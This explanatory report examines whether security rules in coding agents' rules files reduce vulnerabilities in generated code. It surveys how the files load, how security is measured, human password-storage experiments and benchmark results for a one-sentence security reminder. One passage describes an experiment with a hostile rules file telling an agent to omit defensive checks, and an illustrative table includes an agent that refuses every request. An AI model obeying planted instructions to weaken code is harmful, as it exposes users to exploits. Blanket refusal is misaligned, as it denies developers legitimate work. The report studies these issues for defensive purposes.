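# Do written security rules in a coding agent's context reduce vulnerabilities in the code it writes?

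## What a rules file is and how the security of generated code is measured

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a software project), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Developers steer these agents with rules files, which are plain-text files of standing instructions that sit in the repository and load automatically when an agent works on the project. Common names are CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and, for the code editor Cursor, .cursorrules. Most of the instructions are practical, such as how to build the program or run its tests. Some files also contain security rules, such as to validate input or keep passwords out of logs. Developers hope these rules will lead the agent to write code with fewer vulnerabilities.

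People who ask an agent for a feature usually describe what it should do and leave security out. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *LAST SECURE CODE BENCHMARK*, gave six leading agents 450 tasks whose specifications never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks ended in working code, but the best agent's code was both working and secure on only 25.1% of them. Adding a few lines to a rules file would be an easy fix if it helped.

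### From the repository into the agent's context

Each Claude Code session begins with an empty context. The context is all the text the model can use when it writes: instructions, files it has read, and its own earlier output. At launch, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it, and joins them into one text. Anthropic's documentation says the files are ordered from broad to specific, so a developer's personal file comes before the project's file. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only once the agent reads or edits something there.

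Codex works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, once per run it joins the AGENTS.md files from the project root down to the working directory, and by default it stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 KiB. Because the most specific files come last, a long general file can use up the limit before Codex adds the rules for, say, a payments folder.

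Whether an agent sees a rule also depends on which file the rule is in. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it, so once someone adds a CLAUDE.md, Claude Code stops reading any security rule that exists only in AGENTS.md. Many projects keep both files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 repositories and found that, among the more popular ones with any rules file, 42.2% had more than one format. It also compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from different files in the same repository, and the guidance differed in 16.1% of the pairs. In one project, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting.

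When the agent writes code, the rules are a small part of its context, which also holds the tool maker's instructions, the developer's request, source files, command output and the agent's earlier steps. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a median length of 485 words for CLAUDE.md files and about 336 for AGENTS.md files. In a long session, Claude Code may compact the conversation, replacing earlier material with a summary to free up space. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but reloads those in subdirectories only when it next touches a file they apply to.

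A rules file does not force the agent to obey it. Claude Code passes the file to the model as a user message after the system prompt (the tool maker's opening instructions), and Anthropic describes the content as "context, not enforced configuration". The company does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) also note in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* that rules files in general can contain guidance the agent does not follow. Researchers therefore have to distinguish adherence, meaning whether the agent does what a rule says, from security, because an agent can follow a weak rule exactly and still write vulnerable code, or ignore a rule and still write safe code.

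### Rules about the code and rules about the agent

Some security rules in these files concern what the agent does on the developer's machine, such as "Never run npm publish", while others concern the code it writes, such as "Do not use eval()" (eval is a function that runs text as program code). Both kinds are written as ordinary sentences and may appear next to each other in the same file.

Claude Code has permission settings that control what the agent can do on the machine, and the program enforces them whether or not the model cooperates. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule makes the program request confirmation, and an allow rule lets the command through. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. Instructions in CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

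*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) estimates how many written security rules a developer could replace with such a setting. Yan extracted sentences containing words such as "must" and "never" from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model labeled 870 of these sentences as security rules and judged whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce each. Two security practitioners then labeled a sample of 180 sentences by hand. Under the strictest standard, where the control has to cover the whole rule, 4.4% had a match. A looser reading gave 14.3%, and the model's labels gave 16.6%. These percentages apply only to the rules the method found, which were about two thirds of the security rules in the files.

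Rules about the content of code are the ones that matter for vulnerabilities in generated code, and they are especially hard to enforce. Permission settings can match a command, a file path or a web domain, but they cannot inspect what a new function does. A permission setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because that rule names a command, but enforcing the eval rule requires a separate tool, such as a scanner that rejects the code. Without such a tool, the rule can only influence the model, and the developer gets no signal as to whether it did.

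### What developers actually write

Most rules files don't address security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and labeled a random sample of 332 by hand. Security content appeared in 14.8% of the sample, compared with 75.9% for testing. Voria and colleagues cite the security figure as 14.5%, which appears in the survey's abstract, while Yan cites 14.8%, which appears in its revised results. The two figures differ by one file (48 against 49). The sample size is a bigger concern because papers tend to quote the percentage alongside the 2,303 files collected, although it comes from only 332. Sampling error alone is about four percentage points in either direction.

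The survey's security category is also broad, covering any "security considerations, vulnerabilities, or best practices". The example it gives is from a project whose services are accessible only within the same workspace by default, so methods do not each need an explicit permission check. This is useful background for an agent but not really an instruction to write safer code, so the share of files with a secure-coding rule is probably below 14.8%.

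Yan's 870 security rules came from 201 of the 481 files, or 42%. This share conflicts less with the earlier evidence than it seems to, because the count includes rules about the agent's conduct, such as committing and pushing code only when asked, and a file needs only one sentence to qualify. By November 2026, Shanto and colleagues still listed security among the underrepresented categories.

Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, gathered 12,110 files for the Cursor editor and classified the instructions in 65 rule files by hand. About 4.4% of those instructions concerned security, including access control. The researchers caution that 65 files cannot represent the whole collection, and most of the repositories were small projects with a single maintainer.

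The rules they found range from precise to nearly empty. "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection" names both a flaw and its remedy (a prepared statement fixes the structure of a database query before the user's input goes in). "Validate all input data" leaves the agent to work out which input to check and what to check it against. Some entries are bare reminders, such as "Security best practices are followed" or "Security concerns". Guidance that names the likely flaw or its remedy is a specific hint, while a general request for secure code is a security reminder. The two may not work equally well, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

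Developers can download security rules instead of writing their own. Wiz, a cloud security company, publishes rules files for common web frameworks, including Flask, Django and React, in versions for most of the popular agents. The company drafted these files using Google's Gemini model.

### Finding the vulnerabilities

To test whether a rule helps, researchers must decide which programs count as vulnerable. They usually start from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered catalogue of software flaw types. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. The catalogue lets studies name flaws consistently, but a CWE number identifies only the type of flaw, not how much damage a particular instance could do. Benchmarks also differ in how many types they cover. Wu and colleagues include 21 of the 25 types on the 2025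 list of most dangerous weaknesses, while the eight earlier benchmarks they compare cover between 4 and 16. A rule that shows no benefit on one benchmark may therefore address flaws that the benchmark doesn't test.

Static analysis scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it, so it works even on code that fails to run. It takes little effort and can search for many types of flaw at once. But it also raises false alarms and misses real flaws. An analyzer may flag a database query as dangerous even though another function has already cleaned the input. It may also miss a page that shows any customer's invoice to any visitor, because a missing permission check leaves no suspicious pattern.

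An exploit test attacks the running program and records whether the attack succeeds. For example, if an agent writes a tool that unpacks archives, the test can feed it a crafted archive and check whether a file lands outside the intended folder. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern match, but it covers only the attack that the test's author had in mind. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) acknowledge that each of their own tests detects one weakness and misses any others in the same code.

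A security test can also be badly built. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues reviewed an existing set of tests and found that many inspected the source text instead of the program's behavior, so code could sometimes pass by containing a particular comment. The experts rewrote the tests. As a check, the researchers pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which doesn't change how it runs, and required the security tests to fail it. Tests that a comment can satisfy are a serious problem for research on rules files in particular, because an agent that has just read a security rule may well write comments about security.

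### Functional, secure, or both

Most recent benchmarks run two sets of tests on each piece of code, one for whether it works and one for whether it is secure. This gives three rates, each a share of all tasks:

- **Functional pass rate:** tasks whose code passes the functional tests.
- **Security pass rate:** tasks whose code passes the security tests.
- **Functional-and-secure rate:** tasks whose code passes both.

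The security pass rate is misleading on its own because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Santos de Moura and colleagues partly address this problem by counting code that fails to compile as not secure, but code that compiles and does very little can still pass. The functional-and-secure rate avoids this problem, so Wu and colleagues use it as their main measure.

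The measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An agent attempts 100 tasks without a security rule, then with rule A, then with rule B. The last column shows an agent that refuses every request. Code that does not work is assumed to pass the security tests.

| Out of 100 tasks | No rule | Rule A | Rule B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 90 | 90 | 86 | 0 |
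| Functional but vulnerable | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Passes security tests | 92 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Functional and secure | 82 | 86 | 82 | 0 |

Rule A cuts the number of vulnerable programs from 8 to 4. This can accurately be reported as a 50% reduction in vulnerabilities or as a rise of four percentage points in the functional-and-secure rate, from 82% to 86%. Rule B also cuts vulnerabilities by 50%, but it breaks four tasks that used to work, so the developer ends up with the same number of usable, secure programs as before. The refusing agent produces no vulnerable programs because it writes no code.

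The starting rate matters just as much. If 70 of the 100 programs had been vulnerable without the rule, the same four-point gain would be a relative reduction of less than 6%. It is hard to judge the practical benefit of a relative reduction without the starting rate. Wiz, for instance, supports its rules files with published reductions of 47% to 56% from a security-minded prompt, but does not give the starting rates.

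### What a fair test needs

Some programming tasks are much easier to get wrong than others. If one group of tasks is run with a rule and a different group without it, any difference in the results may come from the tasks rather than the rule. A fair test runs the same tasks with and without the rule, keeps the model, prompt and repository the same, and compares the results task by task.

Even then, a model's output varies from one run to the next. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 204 pairs of solutions, each pair solving one task with and without a hostile rules file that told the agent to leave out defensive checks. In 30 pairs, about one in seven, only one of the two solutions was secure. The secure solution was the one without the file in 15 of these pairs and the one with the file in the other 15. The file therefore appeared to have an effect on many individual tasks, but the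 total number of secure solutions was the same with and without it. These results do not show what a helpful rule would do, but tests of helpful rules face the same design problem.

The researchers conclude that a shift of fewer than six tasks cannot be distinguished from chance. The same threshold follows from treating each changed task as a coin toss, equally likely to change for better or worse if the file has no effect. Five changes will all go the same way about 6% of the time, which is above the customary 5% cutoff, and six will do so about 3% of the time. When changes go in both directions, the net shift has to be larger. In the invented example, rule A's four-point gain could come from 14 changed tasks out of 100, nine for the better and five for the worse. With 14 changes, a rule that had no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 42% of the time. Running each task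 several times helps separate a steady effect from this noise.

Adding a security file makes the context longer and puts a file where there was none, and either change could affect the code regardless of what the file says. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and Yan cites research in which adding rules helped, but the benefit was not closely related to what the rules said. A study can control for these effects with a neutral file of equal length, on a subject such as project history or formatting, much as a medical trial uses a placebo. If code improves with the security file but not with the neutral one, the improvement can be attributed to the security content. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add a benign control file to their next study, along with at least three runs per task.

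Testing a hundred tasks under three conditions (no file, a neutral file and a security file), with three runs each, takes 900 agent sessions, which is expensive. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each of their tasks only once per condition to limit time and cost.

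## What requests, guidelines and checklists did for human developers

Before coding agents existed, researchers tested whether a written security request changes the code that people produce. As in a test of a rules file, they gave everyone the same task, gave some people an additional sentence about security, and compared the results. Much of this work comes from Alena Naiakshina and colleagues in Germany, who asked students, freelancers and company employees to do the same task, storing the passwords of a website's users.

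A developer can remember to protect passwords and still do it badly, because storing them safely takes several steps. The program should hash each password, which means running it through a function that nobody can practically reverse. It should also add a salt, a random value that gives two identical passwords different hashes. The function should be slow, because an attacker who steals the database will try billions of guesses. Functions such as bcrypt and PBKDF2 are slow because they repeat their computation many times, while MD5, an older function, is so fast that it gives little protection.

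### Students with and without a request

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours in a laboratory to write the registration code for an imaginary university social network in Java. They paid each student 100 euros. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, which includes a tool for hashing passwords. The rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where they had to find a library or write the hashing code themselves.

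None of the ten students without the request protected the passwords, while seven of the ten with it at least hashed them. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 and treated 6 as industry best practice. Four students reached that score, but one of them had a registration page that didn't work, so three of the ten students with the request wrote code that was both functional and secure, compared with none of the ten without it.

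*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students by keeping 18 of the original participants and adding 22, so the two studies are largely one body of evidence. This time the researchers counted any hashed password as secure. Of the 20 students who received the request, 12 met that standard, compared with none of the 20 who did not receive it. Nine of the 12 reached a score of 6.

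The laboratory computers also kept a history of the code, so the researchers could see attempts that students later deleted. Only two of the students who weren't asked to store passwords securely had tried to protect them, compared with 14 of the 20 who were asked. The other six never tried, although secure storage was the stated purpose of their task. They blamed technical difficulties, and one could not get the database connection working and never reached the password code.

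### Freelancers, company developers and pay

Of the 28 students whose code was insecure, 15 said they would have secured it for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 people through Freelancer.com to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site, using JSF. In the task description, they asked about half of the freelancers for secure storage. The statistics exclude one freelancer who suspected the job was a study.

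In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers who received the request hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 who didn't. These counts include people who used plain MD5. By a stricter count, based on the paper's list of individual submissions, only 5 of the 21 with the request reached best practice, compared with 2 of the 21 without it. Such a gap could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The request clearly led more freelancers to hash the passwords, but the evidence that it led more of them to follow best practice is much weaker.

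When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers pointed this out and asked for secure storage, in words a client with no security knowledge might use. Of the eighteen freelancers who received this message, twelve switched to a hash, and four of these reached best practice. Another three used encryption with a secret key, which exposes every password if an attacker obtains the key. The remaining three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, though one of them said "It is very tough to decrypt." Some of the successful changes were quick, and one freelancer added bcrypt in four minutes.

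The researchers also varied the pay, offering some freelancers 100 euros and others 200. In the better-paid group, 11 of 22 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 6 of 20 in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers caution that an experiment of this size could detect only large effects.

Pay affected how many people took the job. When the description asked for security, 11 of 31 people accepted the 100-euro offer and 14 of 20 accepted the 200-euro offer. When it didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted the 100-euro offer. These refusals complicate the main comparison. If the people who turned down the 100-euro job that asked for security were the ones least able to provide it, those who accepted would do better than a random sample.

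*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research. The results were similar, which suggests the students had not ignored security merely because they were in a laboratory.

| Participants | Secure without the request | Secure with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Students (2018) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who believed the job was real (2019) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
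| Freelancers who knew it was a study (2020) | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) adds 36 company developers, who also knew they were in a study. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better hashing settings than either the students or the freelancers. The request still had a significant effect on them, so professional experience did not make it unnecessary.

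### Checklists, warnings and published advice

*Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) tested whether a security checklist helps code reviewers more than a request to focus on security. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, the request made reviewers about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, which told them what to look for, brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code change and the flaw in it.

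Many reviewers who would otherwise have missed the flaw could apparently recognize it once they were looking for security problems. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a longer checklist automatically helps reviewers find more flaws. It doesn't show that checklists are useless, because reviewers who are already concentrating on security have less to gain from one.

In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues turned the password task into a review task. They had 44 freelancers each review a piece of password-storage code that worked but was insecure. In a later summary of the group's work, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report that the findings on security awareness and prompting resembled those of the programming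 studies.

Still, the eightfold improvement among reviewers is a poor guide to what a rule would do for newly written code, because a rules file mostly addresses the job of writing code. A reviewer examines finished code and succeeds by writing "these passwords are in plain text". The author of the code has to foresee the problem while thinking about databases and web forms. The author also has to choose a suitable hash function, set it up correctly and keep the registration page working, and several of the students and freelancers failed at one of these steps.

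Specific advice did help in an experiment by Gorski and colleagues (2018), which Naiakshina and colleagues describe in their freelancer study. The experiment tested security advice built into a programming library with 53 GitHub users. Of the participants who received a warning and advice, 73% improved their insecure code. The timing may explain much of this success. Like a scanner's output, the warning came after the mistake and concerned code the participant had just written, whereas advice in a rules file comes before anyone knows which mistake the coder will make.

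Developers can also write the guidance themselves. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) studied 138 developers who were asked to write password-storage code, half of whom first had to write a specification of how the code should behave. Writing the specification had a small positive effect on security, but participants often failed to store the password securely, even though they said they were confident and knew what they were doing. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Mohanani and colleagues that developers may follow a specification without considering why its rules exist.

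Published advice is an uneven source for security rules. *Developers Need Support, Too* (Acar et al., 2017) analyzed 19 general guides to secure programming and identified important gaps. Advice can also conflict or go out of date. Students in the 2017 password study complained of conflicting recommendations. In the 2018 study, one student took a setting of 1,000 repetitions for PBKDF2 from a 2013 tutorial, although the American standards agency NIST was by then recommending at least 10,000. A rule containing that number would have looked precise and authoritative despite being out of date.

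### Attention, knowledge and motivation

A developer might leave passwords unprotected because they didn't think about security, didn't know how to protect the passwords, or saw no reason to bother. These explanations imply different effects for written rules, and the experiments can partly distinguish between them.

If the problem is attention, even a vague reminder should help, and extra detail should add little. The review experiment by Braz and colleagues and the interviews in the 2017 student study both fit this prediction. In the interviews, all five students who used Spring and did not get the request could explain hashing in some depth, but none had used it. In an earlier pilot, some students already knew how to store passwords securely but added this to their code only after finishing the task, when they reached questions about it in the final survey.

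Developers' attention to security also seems to depend on what else the task involves. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their results with an online experiment in which Acar and colleagues asked 307 GitHub users to complete a single function for storing login details, without mentioning security. Only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text, and 162 of the 307 stored them securely. These participants had more experience than the students, but their task was also short and plainly about passwords, while the students spent hours connecting a web page to a database. A reminder should therefore matter most when the security-sensitive code is a small part of a larger job.

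If developers lack the knowledge to write secure code, a reminder should lead to more attempts but also many wrong remedies. The freelancers fit this pattern. Eight ended up using Base64, including four who had the request from the start. Others relied on MD5 because they had used it before. To help people like these, a rule would have to name the remedy, such as bcrypt, or the tool that applies it.

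The choice of framework gives some support for this. Among the students in the 2018 study who received the request, seven of the ten using Spring reached best practice, compared with two of the ten using JSF. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but Spring's tool uses a safe function, a salt and a reasonable number of repetitions by default. One student in the original experiment scored 6 with this tool even though he could not correctly explain hashing or salting. Developers may not need to understand these techniques if something directs them to a tool that applies them. However, none of these password studies tested an instruction that named bcrypt or the Spring tool, so they cannot show how much such a rule would add to the plain request.

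If the problem is motivation, more information should change little, and a rule should work only if it makes security a condition of finishing the job. It should work better if someone checks the result. One student who had received the request still stored passwords in plain text, and when the researchers asked why, he answered, "I'm lazy." Several students expected a supervisor or security expert to demand protection where it mattered. Many freelancers thought the client should have asked for it in the task description, and one wanted another 20 euros to add it.

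The 20 students without the request in the 2018 study gave a mixture of reasons:

- Eight did not know that hashing and salting were important for password storage.
- Two wrongly believed that the passwords were already secure.
- Eight knew that security was needed but left it out. Three of them said functionality mattered more, two said security was not part of the task, and three gave no reason.
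- Two tried and failed.

Lack of knowledge and lack of motivation therefore appear about equally common, but these answers are weak evidence. The researchers point out that students could have misreported in either direction, for instance by claiming, to avoid embarrassment, that they had known about hashing. Freelancers' self-reports were unreliable too. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks, 14 had sent in an insecure first submission.

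The request also mixes the three explanations, because "Store the passwords securely" reminds people of security, identifies the part of the program that needs it, and makes it a requirement. It names the place where the flaw would occur, so it is closer to a specific hint than to a general security reminder, and the researchers knew in advance that the hint suited the task. A line such as "Security best practices are followed" in a rules file provides only the reminder. The large effects in the password studies are therefore better evidence for a rule like "hash passwords" than for a general appeal to write secure code.

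### Small groups and a single task

The direction of the effect in the password studies is well established, but its size is not. In the 2018 student study, the odds of attempting secure storage were about 19 times higher with the request (95% confidence interval 3 to 220). In the freelancer study, the odds ratio for secure first submissions was 6.6 (1.4 to 37). The studies also come from one research group and use essentially one Java task. Password storage has well-known fixes that take a few lines of code, which isn't true of every flaw. Fixing a missing permission check, for example, requires knowing which users should have access to what.

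Most of the detailed evidence comes from students and freelancers. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith consider students acceptable for studying relative behavior, such as whether asking for security makes code more secure, because the effect appeared in every group they tested. Students are less suitable for estimating how secure professional code is. Their results may also misrepresent the practical gain from asking, since developers who already do well without a request have less room to improve. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, 2024) notes that company developers outperform students and freelancers but are hard to recruit in large numbers, so these experiments provide the least evidence about them.

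### The same request when developers use AI assistants

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task to see whether asking for secure storage still mattered once developers could get code from tools such as ChatGPT. They ran a laboratory study with 21 students in 2023 and an online study with 80 freelancers. Participants received an instruction to use an AI tool of their choice, an instruction to store the password securely, both, or neither. Everyone could use AI tools, including those who weren't told to.

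Many participants used an AI assistant without being told to, but they still concentrated on functionality and often neglected security unless the task asked for it. Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved password storage, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken this effect. Freelancers who received both instructions scored higher than participants who did not use AI.

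It is plausible that the request drew attention to the passwords and made protecting them part of the job, while the assistant supplied the knowledge of how to do it. If so, a short request may accomplish more with a capable model than it did with the freelancers of 2019, who often tried to protect the passwords but chose the wrong method. In this experiment, though, a person still decided what to ask the assistant and which of its suggestions to keep.

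## A general reminder to write secure code

A coding agent receives a request for security directly, without a person deciding how much of it to pass on. If a reminder such as "make sure the code is secure" improves the code, the model must already have been able to write more secure code, because the reminder doesn't explain how.

A task from the Last Secure Code Benchmark, released by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, shows how small the difference between secure and insecure code can be. Six agents rebuilt the part of a Java program that imports settings from uploaded files in YAML, a common text format. By default, the library that reads YAML lets a file create almost any kind of Java object, so an attacker can upload a file that writes to the server's disk. The library also has a safe mode that rejects such files. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe mode, although nobody had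 mentioned security. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 chose the default, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for the import feature, but none of them used a malicious file.

A reminder could plausibly change this choice, because a model that has learned about the safe mode only has to take attackers into account when it chooses. But a reminder can't supply a remedy the model never learned, or facts about the project that appear nowhere in the context, such as which customers may see which records.

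### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these vulnerabilities, 115 come from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. In the smallest task, the agent fills in only the functions where the flaw used to be (a median of 94 lines removed). In the next, it rewrites the whole file (480 lines), and in the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project (2,480 lines).

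The agent being tested gets a description of what the missing code should do. An AI agent drafted these descriptions without seeing the fix and was told to give no guidance for or against security. A second AI agent, which could see the fix, checked the descriptions for wording that gave the fix away or forced the vulnerable design. Five security experts then did the same check. The agents being tested could build and run the project, but they had no internet access and never saw the tests used to grade them. A typical task has 11 functional tests and 5 exploit tests. The researchers kept a task only if the known fix passed both sets and the unfinished project passed neither.

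Wu and colleagues chose hard cases, with large repositories and fixes that span many lines and files. Every task also involves code where a developer once made a serious mistake. The benchmark therefore can't show how often everyday code is vulnerable. It is better suited to comparing the same agent with and without a reminder.

The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max drafted the tests and descriptions and was one of the six agents. It ranked in the middle, and the researchers see no sign that drafting them gave it an advantage.

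### Results without a reminder

Claude Fable 5 had the highest functional-and-secure rate, at 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 24.7%, Qwen3.8-Max 22.0%, GLM-5.3 21.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 18.0% and Kimi-K3 16.4%. Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, so most of their failures were working programs that still had the vulnerability. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced code that was both working and secure.

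Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and solved the most tasks securely, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps and solved fewer securely. Each agent's secure solutions also mostly took about as many steps as its vulnerable ones. The researchers conclude that security comes from a choice the agent makes while writing, not from an extra round of checking. If so, a reminder that the agent reads before writing could influence that choice.

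### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents on all 450 tasks. In one sentence added to the end of each task statement, they asked for code that met the functional requirements and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Functional and secure, no reminder | Functional and secure, with reminder | Gain in points | Insecure share of working code, no reminder | Insecure share of working code, with reminder |
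|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 21.5 | 72% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 16.9 | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 15.6 | 75% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 1.1 | 76% | 73% |

Without the reminder, 401 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 450 solutions worked, of which 111 were secure and 290 (72%) were vulnerable. With the reminder, the published percentages correspond to 394 working solutions, of which 208 were secure and 186 (47%) were vulnerable. This is a large improvement for one sentence, but close to half of the working code still had the flaw.

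The reminder had little effect on whether the code worked. With it, GPT-5.6-Sol produced seven fewer working solutions and Qwen3.8-Max produced eleven more. There is no obvious reason why a security reminder would make more programs work, so changes of this size are probably ordinary variation between runs.

The researchers ran each task only once and did not test a neutral sentence of the same length. Even so, the three stronger agents each gained between 70 and 97 secure solutions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose only from 81 to 86, which could easily be chance. Security experts who examined 20 of its failures from the main run found gaps in basic defenses, including input checks that existed in name only. The model also wrote working code less often than the others. A reminder may do little for a model that cannot reliably implement the defenses.

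Claude Fable 5, the best agent without a reminder, was not among the four that received one, so the effect of a reminder on it is still unknown. The reminder came at the end of the developer's own request, next to the task. It might have less effect in a rules file, where it would be one of many instructions.

### Which flaws respond

Wu and colleagues describe how the reminder affected five types of flaw in the three agents that improved. The rates below are functional-and-secure rates, and those without the reminder are averages over the three agents.

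| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization | A file makes the program create dangerous objects | 19% | About 50% |
| Path and file handling | A crafted file name leads outside the intended folder | 25% | About 50% |
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside a block of memory | 35% | About 50% |
| Server-side request forgery | A user makes the server fetch something it should refuse | 3% | Still near the bottom |
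| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold | 0% | Still near the bottom |

Results improved the most for insecure deserialization, the flaw in the YAML example. The fix is usually well known and takes little code, so an agent that thinks of it can apply it quickly.

Memory safety had less room to improve because careful programmers include many of the checks anyway. In one task from libheif, a library for reading image files, agents had to write code that follows references from one image to another. The original code crashed on a malformed file that contained no references. Five of the six agents handled that case without a reminder. Qwen3.8-Max did so by stopping the loop when the list of references was empty, though it never mentioned malformed files in its working notes. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code structured like the vulnerable original, and that code crashed.

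### Is an unstated policy the reason?

According to the researchers, the two types hardly responded because they depend on a policy about how people will use the program. An agent can tell from the code that it needs to check for the end of a memory block, but someone has to tell it whether a server may open a particular file or a report may include a particular value. A request to "be secure" does not supply that information.

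LocalAI, a program for running AI models on your own server, fits this explanation fairly well. A user can give it the address of a model collection, and an address beginning with "file://" makes the server read from its own disk. The task description specified how to handle these addresses but not which folders were allowed. All six agents wrote code that let the server read files outside the models folder, including the system's list of user accounts. The known fix adds a check that the file is inside the models folder. A cautious programmer might have guessed that some limit was needed, but choosing this folder required knowing what the feature was for.

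The explanation doesn't fit as well for a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to define a group of settings that included the password for a signing key. All six copied the labeling style of neighboring settings, which caused the password to appear in reports that users publish. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the settings appeared in the report and described this as intended.

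Keeping passwords out of published reports is a general rule rather than one specific to syft. It is the sort of rule that developers put in a CLAUDE.md file, and the field was plainly a password. None of the agents mentioned this in their notes. The task description stated that the group of settings should appear in the reports, and the neighboring code printed every field. Both suggested including the password, and the agents apparently didn't notice that the general rule applied.

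These examples come from runs without the reminder, so they cannot show what the agents considered when they received it. They do suggest that the researchers' category combines two problems. Sometimes the agent lacks a fact about the project, which more attention could not solve. Sometimes it has the relevant facts but fails to connect them with a rule it probably knows, and more attention could solve that.

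The researchers' own grouping gives another reason for doubt, because they also count access control (who may do what) and input validation (which input to reject) among the defenses that depend on an unstated policy. They don't report reminder results for these types or for injection, but the overall averages allow a rough estimate. If the three responsive types reached about 50% and the two unresponsive ones stayed near zero, the combined average for the remaining types must have risen from about 23% to roughly 40%. Unless injection accounts for nearly all of this increase, access control and input validation improved too. That would mean a missing policy makes a flaw harder to prevent, but a reminder can still help.

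A direct test would be to state the policy, for example "read only files inside the models folder", and run the same tasks again. A sharp rise in the rate for request forgery would strongly support the explanation. Wu and colleagues did not run this test. Their evidence is also limited, with only seven vulnerabilities for request forgery and eight for information exposure.

### Knowing a remedy and applying it

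Wu and colleagues take the insecure code that remained after the reminder as a sign that models still lack knowledge of secure coding. Other research suggests that models often have this knowledge but use it badly.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, a model that anyone can download, to write a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. If an attacker enters program code as a name, the page may run it. The remedy for this flaw, known as cross-site scripting, is to convert special characters so that the browser displays them as text. When the researchers asked for secure code, the model reasoned about security but only removed blank spaces from the ends of the name, which gave no protection.

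The researchers then trained QwQ 32B on about 1,300 worked examples in which another model listed the types of flaw that might occur, considered which ones applied, and then wrote the code. QwQ 32B's functional-and-secure rate on CWEval, a benchmark of short programs, rose from 48.2% to 62.2% with no reminder in the prompt. In a separate experiment, training only on injection flaws also made the model's code safer against memory flaws, so it seems to have learned to look for flaws as well as how to fix particular ones.

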